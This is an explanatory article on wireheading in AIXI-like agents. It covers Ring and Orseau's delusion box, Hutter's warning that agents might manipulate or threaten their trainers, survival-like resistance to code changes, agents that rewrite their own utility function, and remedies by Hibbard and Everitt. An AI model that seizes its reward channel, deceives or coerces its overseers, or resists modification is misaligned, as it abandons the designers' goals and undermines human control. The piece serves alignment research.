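# Wireheading and the Delusion Box in AIXI-like Agents

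## What is AIXI, and what does it try to maximise?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and covered it at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings, and it acts to maximise the total reward it expects to receive. A reward is a number that arrives from outside the agent, which its designers intend as a score for how well it is doing. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter xi (ξ), Hutter's symbol for the agent's starting beliefs.

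No computer can finish the calculation AIXI requires, but AIXI matters as a reference point. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls it a "sound and complete mathematical model for a super intelligent agent". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, still places "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

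A long-running argument about AIXI concerns wireheading, in which an agent built to maximise a number seizes control of that number instead of doing the task it is meant to measure. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined agents modelled on AIXI with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. AIXI's definition already gives a reason to expect trouble from such a device.

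### The choice rule

At each time step, the agent sends an action to the environment (everything the agent interacts with), and the environment returns an observation. The observation contains a reward plus everything else the agent receives, such as a camera image. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two separate programs. Each program reads what the other writes and has a memory that the other cannot inspect. Hutter includes a reward because the environment will contain the people who train the agent, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

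If the agent knew which program it was facing, it could in principle test every possible plan against that program and take the best one. Because it doesn't know, Hutter borrows from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. He treats every program as a candidate and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance that ℓ flips of a fair coin would spell it out. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. These weights are the universal prior, and they express Occam's razor in exact numbers. Only an observation that contradicts a program can rule it out, however long the program is.

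To choose an action, AIXI first discards every program that would have answered its past actions with anything other than the observations it actually received. Then it considers policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any sequence of observations, so it includes reactions to things that haven't happened yet. For each policy, AIXI works out the total reward that the policy would collect from each surviving program, multiplies each total by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It finds the policy with the largest sum, performs that policy's next action, and does the whole thing again when a new observation comes in. As a formula:

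> next action = the next action of the policy *p* that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *V*(*p*, *q*)

The sum Σ runs over all surviving programs *q*, ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, and *V*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward that policy *p* would get from *q* between now and some cutoff step.

Hutter's version counts every step before the cutoff in full and ignores every step after it, while other versions use weights that fade with distance. Such a weighting scheme is called a horizon function. Hutter regards the definition as having no important adjustable parts apart from the horizon and some dependence on the programming language used to measure program length.

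### A small example

Suppose only two programs remain, one 3 bits long and one 4 bits long. (Real candidates would be far longer, and there would be infinitely many.) The agent can go left or right, and the programs make the same predictions about going left but different predictions about going right.

| Candidate environment | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
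| Long program (4 bits) | 1/16 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights are two to one, so the short program has probability 2/3 and the long one 1/3. With one step remaining, the expected reward is 1/2 for going left and 1/3 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

With ten steps left, AIXI goes right instead. Going left every time earns 5. Going right once reveals which program is true. Under the short program, the agent earns nothing on that step and 4.5 from the other nine. Under the long program, it keeps going right and earns 10. The expected total from trying right first is 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 10, or about 6.3. Hutter did not have to add a separate rule for exploration, because AIXI's formula already considers policies that react to what the agent finds.

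### In what sense is it optimal?

AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. No agent, including AIXI, can get the highest reward in every environment.

Hutter shows this with a pair of environments that he calls heaven and hell. Each offers two actions, and the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one environment, starting with action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and starting with action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the actions swap roles. An agent that knew its environment would collect the maximum reward, but if it doesn't know, either first action would earn it 0 forever in one of the two environments. Learning can't help, because the agent finds out which environment it is in only after taking its first action, which it can't undo.

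In pure prediction, where the predictor's guesses don't affect what happens next, Solomonoff's method has strong guarantees: its forecasts rapidly approach those of the true environment, and its losses stay close to those of a predictor who knew the truth all along. Hutter shows that guarantees this strong can't hold for agents in general, as the example above illustrates. He instead defines one policy as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI ranks highest by definition because it maximises that expected reward. In the 2003 text, Hutter says he also expects AIXI to be universally optimal, which is a stronger claim, and that a proof would need to show that his ordering is a reliable measure of intelligence.

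He does prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that *every* policy is Pareto optimal in this setting, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A more useful result covers narrower classes of environments, such as repeated games or many classification tasks, where some policy can eventually do about as well as an agent that knew the true environment. An agent built like AIXI, but with a prior over only such a class, will eventually do about as well too.

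The same average underlies a well-known measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, extracted what they had in common, and turned that into an equation that applies to any machine. An agent's score is its expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the maximum score because the score is essentially what AIXI maximises. The score therefore counts any reward the agent receives, however the agent obtained it.

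AIXI cannot be computed exactly, because its sum runs over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an answer. At best, an algorithm can eventually settle on AIXI's action, without ever signalling that it has settled. Hutter also defines a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to *l* bits long that take at most time *t* per step. It uses only programs proven never to overestimate their own expected future reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Each step takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* computation. For programs of 100 bits, 2^*l* exceeds 10^30, and the initial search for proofs takes additional time. In 2009 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues described a much rougher approximation, which has had some success with simple games such as a partly hidden version of Pac-Man. Nobody has observed AIXI itself in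 action, so every claim about how it would behave, including those about wireheading, comes from reasoning about its definition.

### The reward is only an input

The rewards in *V*(*p*, *q*) are numbers that a program outputs as part of an observation. The formula has no term for what the reward was meant to measure, such as a clean floor or a cured patient.

In the small example, suppose "left" means sweeping a floor, for which a supervisor sends the agent a reward of 0.5, and "right" means reaching for the supervisor's transmitter in a cabinet. The cabinet is locked in the short program. In the long program it is open, and the agent can send itself a reward of 1 at every step. The arithmetic is the same as before, so with ten steps to go, AIXI tries the cabinet. If it opens, AIXI spends the remaining steps rewarding itself instead of sweeping.

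*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) uses separate symbols for the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. In the paper's example, a household robot learns that it can get the maximum reading by standing in the shower, because this shorts out its reward sensor. Its observed reward is then perfect, while its true reward may be close to zero. In these terms, AIXI maximises expected *observed* reward. The two rewards agree as long as the channel between them works, but AIXI has no reason to keep it working unless doing so yields more expected observed reward.

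### Where the word comes from, and who saw the problem early

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner published experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. When a rat pushed a bar, current ran through a wire to a reward centre, and the rat pushed the bar again. Later experiments tested how far rats would go for more. The science fiction writer Larry Niven used the idea in his 1969 novella "Death by Ecstasy" and called people with such implants "wireheads". In his stories they usually die from neglecting their basic needs. AI researchers later applied Niven's word to machines.

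In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the comparison between the rat and the agent exact for agents that learn from reward, because the rat's action raises its reward signal just as the agent's action raises its observed reward. He adds that the match can't be so precise for agents that have no reward signal. AIXI is also the purer case, since a rat at the bar still has a body that needs food, whereas AIXI has nothing to neglect except future reward.

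Hutter discussed this problem years before the delusion box was introduced. The usual reference is page 239 of his 2005 book, but the discussion already appears in the January 2003 report. Hutter warns that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and he thinks this applies to any intelligence above the human level. Where there are no humans to manipulate, he writes, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But he thinks such hacking is unlikely to help the agent survive in the long run, so AIXI will probably resist it, just as most people avoid hard drugs.

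That reassurance assumes that wireheading ruins the agent, which is a guess about the world. In the small example, suppose the open transmitter gives a reward of 1 per step for three steps and then burns the agent out, so it receives nothing more. Trying the cabinet is now worth 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 4, and sweeping is worth 5, so AIXI sweeps. So Hutter is right that a long enough view can keep the agent from wireheading when wireheading is ruinous. But if the agent can take over the transmitter and also keep itself running, the drug comparison is no reason for it to hold back.

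The other early warning usually cited came from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013) trace it, in an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki, to a post on the SL4 mailing list archived under January 2005. They summarise Yudkowsky as arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Hutter described the same mechanism but made the opposite forecast. Hibbard had meanwhile proposed an AI that would learn to value the "long-term life satisfaction" of humans. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* he concedes that this was a mistake, because such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he classes it as a case of the general problem on Hutter's page 239.

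A possible repair appeared even earlier, in an April 2002 mailing-list post titled "Re: decision theory papers", which asks how to move the scoring out of the environment and into the agent. The post suggests that an agent's objectives should be able to concern the internal state of the environment, not only the information the agent receives from it. Otherwise, it argues, one can't explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. This is hard to do, the post notes, because an environment in this framework could be any program, and there was very little theory about what happens inside an arbitrary program, let alone how to define a goal in terms of it.

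## What did Ring and Orseau's delusion box show?

Ring and Orseau expressed the worry about reward sensors as a mathematical model. They concluded that three of the four kinds of ideal agent they considered, including the kind AIXI belongs to, would choose to falsify their own inputs. The exception was the knowledge-seeking agent, though later work showed that noise can trap it.

### The model

The environment consists of an inner environment, which is the actual world with the floor to sweep, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. Each action the agent takes combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a program for the box. The box runs the program on every observation from the inner environment and passes the output to the agent. At first, the program leaves the observations unchanged.

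The box stands for any mechanism that gives an agent direct control over its inputs, such as access to the hardware that delivers its reward. In the model, the agent can use the box and still send a normal action in the same step. The inner environment can't read the box's program, so nothing there can react to it. The agent must discover that part of its action controls the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough to be as confident of this as their argument requires.

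All four agents choose actions the same way AIXI does. They differ only in their utility functions, which define what each agent maximises, and in the future steps they count.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy a fixed test (at most once), otherwise 0 | All, each counting half as much as the one before |
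| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of everything it has done and seen | Only the step exactly *m* ahead |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with the universal prior. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments don't depend on that prior. They therefore apply to a much wider family of agents. He also remarks that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau are open about this, presenting seven "statements" supported by "arguments" and saying that they give proofs where they can.

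### When a reward maximiser uses the box

P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to a delusion box existing, and *r* is the average reward per step it expects without using one.

If there is a box, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. Using the box is therefore worth at least P(DB) per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns *r* in worlds that have one and at most 1 in worlds that don't. That is worth at most P(DB) × *r* + (1 − P(DB)). Using the box is certainly better once the first quantity exceeds the second:

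> P(DB) > P(DB) × *r* + 1 − P(DB), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 per step for sweeping floors will use the delusion box by the time it is two-thirds sure that one exists. If the reward is 0.9 per step, it will use the box by the time it is 91% sure. An agent with a higher reward may need more certainty, but the threshold is below 1 whenever the reward per step, *r*, is below 1, so enough evidence that the box exists will always lead it to use the box.

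The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation uses the maximum reward for honest work in every world without a box. If honest work yields *r* in those worlds too, the break-even point falls to P(DB) = *r*, which is 0.5 for the sweeper. It falls further if the agent can return to work after a failed attempt, which is why AIXI tried the supervisor's cabinet when it gave only a one-in-three chance that it was open.

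The agent can still send ordinary actions, so nothing in the model forces it to stop sweeping, but it has nothing more to gain from doing so. Requiring proof before any change of behaviour would not help. Ring and Orseau say in a footnote that the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement, would also use the box.

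The weak point is the assumption about exploration. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, note that AIXI doesn't in general explore enough to end up behaving optimally, and that a bad prior can make it perform poorly forever. In his master's thesis, *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated an extreme case by giving an AIXI-like agent a strong prior belief that the adjacent squares were traps. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation because it expected to lose too much reward by checking. An agent like that would never find a delusion box either. So the threshold describes what AIXI does once it is convinced that there is a box, and whether it becomes convinced depends on its prior and its surroundings.

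### Goals and predictions are easy to fake too

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations pass a test, so it can use the delusion box to produce observations that pass, even though it has no reward signal to corrupt. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent prefers the quicker route, whether that is using the box or achieving the goal without it.

Suppose a sequence of 3 observations would satisfy the test, while reaching the goal in the inner environment takes 10 actions. Faking the observations is worth at least P(DB) × 2^(−3), and the honest route is worth 2^(−10). The agent therefore uses the box by the time the probability that one exists, P(DB), exceeds 2^(−7), or 1/128, which is less than 1%. This threshold halves with each step the box saves, so it shrinks fast for long projects. If the honest route also took 3 steps, the threshold would be 1 and the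 agent would have no reason, on this argument, to use the box.

The box attracts the prediction-seeking agent because it can make observations easy to predict. A real environment is complicated, and the agent will make many mistakes before it learns to predict it. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidate environments by weight, so the number of mistakes is roughly the number of times the full prior must be halved to reach the weight of the true environment. If that weight is 2^(−1000), the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes. But it doesn't need to identify its exact environment before it can exploit the box. All the candidates that contain a box might together weigh 2^(−20), and then about 20 mistakes are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them. (The weights are invented, but the group must weigh more than any one of its members.) The agent can then program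 the box to output a constant and predict that constant correctly forever.

The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations, so they no longer see it. Ring and Orseau think this makes these two agents a closer match to human drug users than the reinforcement-learning agent is.

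### Why the knowledge-seeking agent was supposed to resist

The knowledge-seeking agent seeks a history to which its prior assigned low probability. In Ring and Orseau's setting, this amounts to ruling out as many candidate environments as possible. The box doesn't help, because the agent wrote the box's program and can predict its output, so that output can't rule out any candidate that contains such a box. With the weights above, an agent that keeps using the box can never get the combined weight of the surviving candidates below 2^(−20), whereas watching the inner environment can bring it down towards 2^(−1000).

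When Muehlhauser (2013) asked for the intuition in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau answered that an agent can't supply itself with new knowledge because "it already knows what it would introduce". He suspected, but wasn't sure, that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

Ring and Orseau's argument has a gap. It covers only a variant of the agent that already knows which environment it is in but still scores its history by the prior of an agent that doesn't know. They expected the learning agent to converge on the same behaviour, but they didn't prove it. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proved that, for a class of horizon functions, a learning agent of this type eventually does as well as the informed one. Leike and Hutter, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), describe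 the result as covering all deterministic computable environments, meaning those in which the same actions always bring the same observations. The result mostly closes the gap for such environments.

### The trouble with noise

Hibbard (2014) states in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument requires the box's program to be unable to generate random output. If the box could flip coins, the agent would be unable to predict the output despite knowing the program, and every flip would make the agent's history less probable.

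The agent can have this kind of trouble without a box. Suppose it can spend ten steps either watching flips of a fair coin or looking behind a door at one of two equally likely, unchanging scenes. Any particular sequence of ten flips has probability 1/1024. Each scene has probability 1/2, and looking at it for nine more steps doesn't lower that. An agent that seeks improbable histories will therefore watch the coin. In the interview, Orseau conceded that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well consider this a form of self-delusion.

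Orseau was by then finishing a replacement agent. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent whose utility is information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about which environment it is in. In the example, an agent that knows the coin is fair gains no information from a flip, but it gains one bit from opening the door because that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Orseau and his co-authors show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

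Aslanides tested the difference in AIXIjs, a set of small simulations that run in a web browser, using agents that move around a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. When he put a tile that emitted random observations next to the starting position, the agent with the 2011 utility function stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-gain agent ignored it. In a maze without that tile, where the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, the information-gain agent explored an average of 99% of the grid in 200 steps, compared with 87% for the agent with the 2011 utility function.

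As far as I can extend this argument, it answers Hibbard's caveat for a box whose randomness the agent already understands. The agent would learn nothing from the box's output, which would also block its view of things it could still learn about.

 

Once such an agent has nothing left to learn, however, every action is worth zero to it. The simulated version then wandered at random, and nothing would stop it from entering a delusion box.

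Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that the agent's goal is too specialised, because people want machines that do many different jobs and its goal includes none of them. He adds that the agent would still have reasons to do harmful things in pursuing its goal, such as taking resources from others. He proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations.

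### What changes when the agent can die

Hutter had hoped that the danger of ruining itself would keep AIXI from hacking its reward. Ring and Orseau's second model includes such a danger, and the reinforcement-learning agent still uses the delusion box.

The model builds on Ring and Orseau's companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), in which the environment could read the agent's code and the agent could change it. An agent could then alter itself so badly that it no longer pursued its utility function, which they treat as a kind of death. In the delusion box paper, the environment can also write to the code. Each action now includes a proposed next version of the agent, and the environment returns the version that will run on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment.

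For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, choosing action 0 deletes the agent's program for a single step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless.

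Ring and Orseau then argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. They show this for a special case with two conditions:

- The environment can replace the agent with only one other program, the "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action, always sets the box to output 0, and never changes back.
- The agent can still see everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, while the box supplies a false one.

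An intact agent that knows its environment will set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they act alike.

The reasoning is sound within the special case, but it depends heavily on the replacement program being the simpleton. Suppose the environment could instead install a program that always sets the box to 1. The reward would stay at its maximum after the replacement, so the reinforcement-learning agent would have no reason to resist, while the survival agent would resist as before. The reinforcement-learning agent protects its code only where its reward depends on that code. The argument also concerns agents that already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau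 consider it reasonable to assume that learning agents would end up behaving similarly.

Ring and Orseau are more tentative about the other agents. A goal-seeker might first find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal honestly if that seemed safe enough. The prediction-seeker faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs to watch the world to stay alive, but watching leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker must also protect its code, because it would learn nothing as a simpleton. But staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything, so it can't become a pure survival agent.

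### A simulated wirehead

AIXIjs also includes a demonstration of wireheading. Aslanides added a tile to the maze that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After stepping on it, the agent receives a reward of roughly 10^16 with every observation, the largest whole number that JavaScript can safely handle, while the ordinary dispenser gives 100 at a time. The agent is a rough approximation of AIXI that plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

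At first the agent searched for the dispenser as usual. Once it was within six steps of the tile, it stopped searching and went straight there. After that it had no incentive to do anything useful, because every action gave the same enormous reward.

The outcome was close to inevitable, because the prize was so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the tile worked would be worth more than the dispenser. Aslanides calls wireheading "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximiser and says that he designed the demo to illustrate this. The agent also turned towards the tile before it had ever stepped on one, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The simulation therefore doesn't show an agent discovering from experience that it can control its own inputs, a step that Ring and Orseau also assumed.

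A toy like this can still show that the behaviour doesn't require unlimited computing power, and that a short planning horizon only delays it until the opportunity is close. It can also expose unexpected problems. In another of Aslanides's experiments, the two agents that seek out noise collected more reward than the approximation of AIXI, although in theory no agent with the same beliefs should beat it on average. He considered two explanations, a weakness in the planner and a bug in the code, but found neither plausible and left the result unexplained.

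## Can the agent be given a goal that it has no reason to fake?

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents use the delusion box because their utility depends on what they observe. The first fixes therefore make utility depend on the state of the world, as far as the agent can infer it.

### Scoring the modelled world

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Suppose a sweeping robot could tape a picture of a clean floor over its camera. If it has learned how its camera works, its model predicts that the lens will be covered and the floor will still be dirty. Because utility is calculated from the dirty floor in the model, taping up the picture would not increase utility and would stop the robot from seeing where the dirt is.

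Hibbard works through two tiny environments in which the agent can overwrite its own observations. In one, a true-or-false variable takes a fresh random value every fourth step, and the agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it observes the variable, it can predict three values in four with certainty and has to guess the other, which gives an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

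Hibbard acknowledges that he is arguing from examples and hasn't proved the result for a broad class of agents. The examples are also very simple, since the agent's actions don't affect the variables it predicts. He notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment could predict everything without observing it. Such an agent would have no reason either to keep its observations accurate or to fake them.

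Writing the goal down is the harder problem, because a designer can't refer to "the variable for the floor" in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a description that software later matches to something in the learned model. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find John Smith and whatever represents his health in its model. The match may fail, or several things may fit the description.

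Hibbard therefore accepts that his approach needs prior assumptions about the environment. He expects that people designing machines for the physical world can make such assumptions, but AIXI's environment could be any program. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines optimal behaviour for a general class of utility functions that includes Hibbard's, but the designer still has to find the right one.

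Even a goal about the world can reward self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a utility function that equals the reward sensor's reading. This is a valid function of the world's state, but it is highest when the sensor is stuck at its maximum. The paper proves that the incentive for self-delusion disappears if utility doesn't depend on the state of the sensors, and stays small if the sensors can change utility only slightly.

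### Learning what to value

If nobody can write the goal down, the agent might be able to learn it. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *value learning* traces this proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's agent resembles AIXI, but it starts with many possible utility functions, assigns each a probability, and updates those probabilities as it acts and observes. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains a problem with this design. The agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would assign to the utility functions if that future came about, so if it can control its evidence, it can also control the goal it uses to judge the result.

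Everitt and Hutter show what follows, using a chess-playing agent that treats its reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose it, and it can make its reward sensor show anything it likes. It is considering two hypotheses, of which the first is true:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Utility of a neutral position | Utility of a loss |
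|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1. Only the second hypothesis allows a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent expects to end up certain that losing is good, and it values this plan at 1. An honest move to the neutral position is worth 0 under either hypothesis, so the agent deludes itself and loses.

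In general, after a reward of *r*, the only hypotheses left assign the current state a utility of exactly *r*, so the agent's expected utility always equals its reward. Without a further constraint, this value learner makes the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser.

Everitt and Hutter add a constraint that compares two predictions: the reward the sensor will show, and the reward the agent ought to get, given its uncertainty about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to. Everitt and Hutter call such actions consistency-preserving.

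The deluded loss fails this test because the sensor is certain to show 1, while that reward has a probability of only 1/3 under the hypotheses. An honest loss passes and is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral move also passes and is worth 0, so the agent now chooses it.

The constraint works because an allowed action can't shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a direction it can foresee. Everitt and Hutter adapted this principle from one in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015). They compare it to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there's milk, but seeing the milk should. Self-delusion is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

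A toy simulation compared the two agents in 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor settings: accurate, sign-reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3, the highest possible reward. The constrained agent chose only from the allowed actions, and under most parameter settings all of these left the sensor accurate. The agents only had to pick a state to go to, so the simulation does little more than check the mathematics.

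The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, whereas AIXI plans over many steps. It also assumes that the agent's two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate. To satisfy this assumption in the simulation, Everitt and Hutter picked out two states that were certain to be free of delusion, and the agent used them to calculate the probabilities of its ten candidate utility functions. They leave open how well the method would work if the predictions agreed only approximately.

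*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can influence what it learns over many steps can knowingly choose a plan that is worse than another by every one of its candidate reward functions. As an invented example, suppose plan A scores 2 by the first function and 10 by the second, and leads the agent to adopt the first. Plan B scores 1 and 9, and leads it to adopt the second. The agent judges each plan by the function it would adopt under that plan, so it values A at 2 and B at 9 and picks B, even though B is worse by both functions.

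### When the reward may already be wrong

Everitt and Hutter assumed that the reward sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption, using the example of a house robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower. In their model, an unknown rule turns each state's true reward, a number between 0 and 1, into its observed reward. They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

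They prove that if the rule could be anything, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the maximum possible. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take any environment and build a twin in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. Choose the twin's corruption rule so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards as before.
2. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the twin.
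3. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest total in the twin is then *t* − *m*.
4. The agent's regret is *M* − *G* in the original and (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m* in the twin. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of that or more.
5. Now start with the environment in which *M* − *m* is largest. That gap is the most regret any policy could suffer anywhere, so every policy risks at least half of it.

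For example, with 100 steps, *M* = 90 and *m* = 10, an agent that earns 90 in the original has no regret there but a regret of 80 in the twin. An agent that earns 50 has a regret of 40 in each.

The robot can't solve its problem just by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the reward for cakes might be the false one and the reward for showering the real one. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since under the theorem the observed reward can be unrelated to the true one.

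The next result is more troubling for value learning. Even if only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can never get stuck, an agent that uses the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. This is because it may have no way to find out which states are corrupt.

One approach is to give the agent better feedback. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so the robot in the shower gets no evidence that its sensor is broken. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state while in other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

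Suppose at most *q* states give corrupt feedback. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state if it can check each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, true reports always outnumber corrupt ones. With one corrupt state, reports from three different states are enough.

Everitt and colleagues think stories about human life, or careful human evaluations in the lab, could realistically meet these conditions. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The guarantee concerns faulty senses, so if the people giving the feedback all make the same mistake, collecting feedback from more places won't correct it.

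Where better feedback isn't available, the agent can optimise less hard. One way is quantilisation, Jessica Taylor's idea of choosing at random among good options instead of always taking the best one. In the simplest version, the agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When high rewards are common and at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, the right threshold keeps average regret per step at or below about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

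Everitt and colleagues tested this in AIXIjs on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
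|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile each agent picked. All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile. An even choice among these would give averages of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are fairly close to this, but with one goal the agents with the two higher thresholds averaged much less, so something besides the random choice must have affected those runs.

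In the model, corruption is also a fixed property of each state. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent can change the corruption through its own actions, for example by building a delusion box around itself.

### Judging plans by the current goal

An agent might also rewrite the goal itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates plans:

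- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that point, so it makes the change.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its current utility function but doesn't take into account that modifying itself will alter its later actions. It is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident.
- A **realistic** agent uses its current utility function and does take this into account. A future self that is satisfied with every outcome would play worse chess, so it leaves the function alone.

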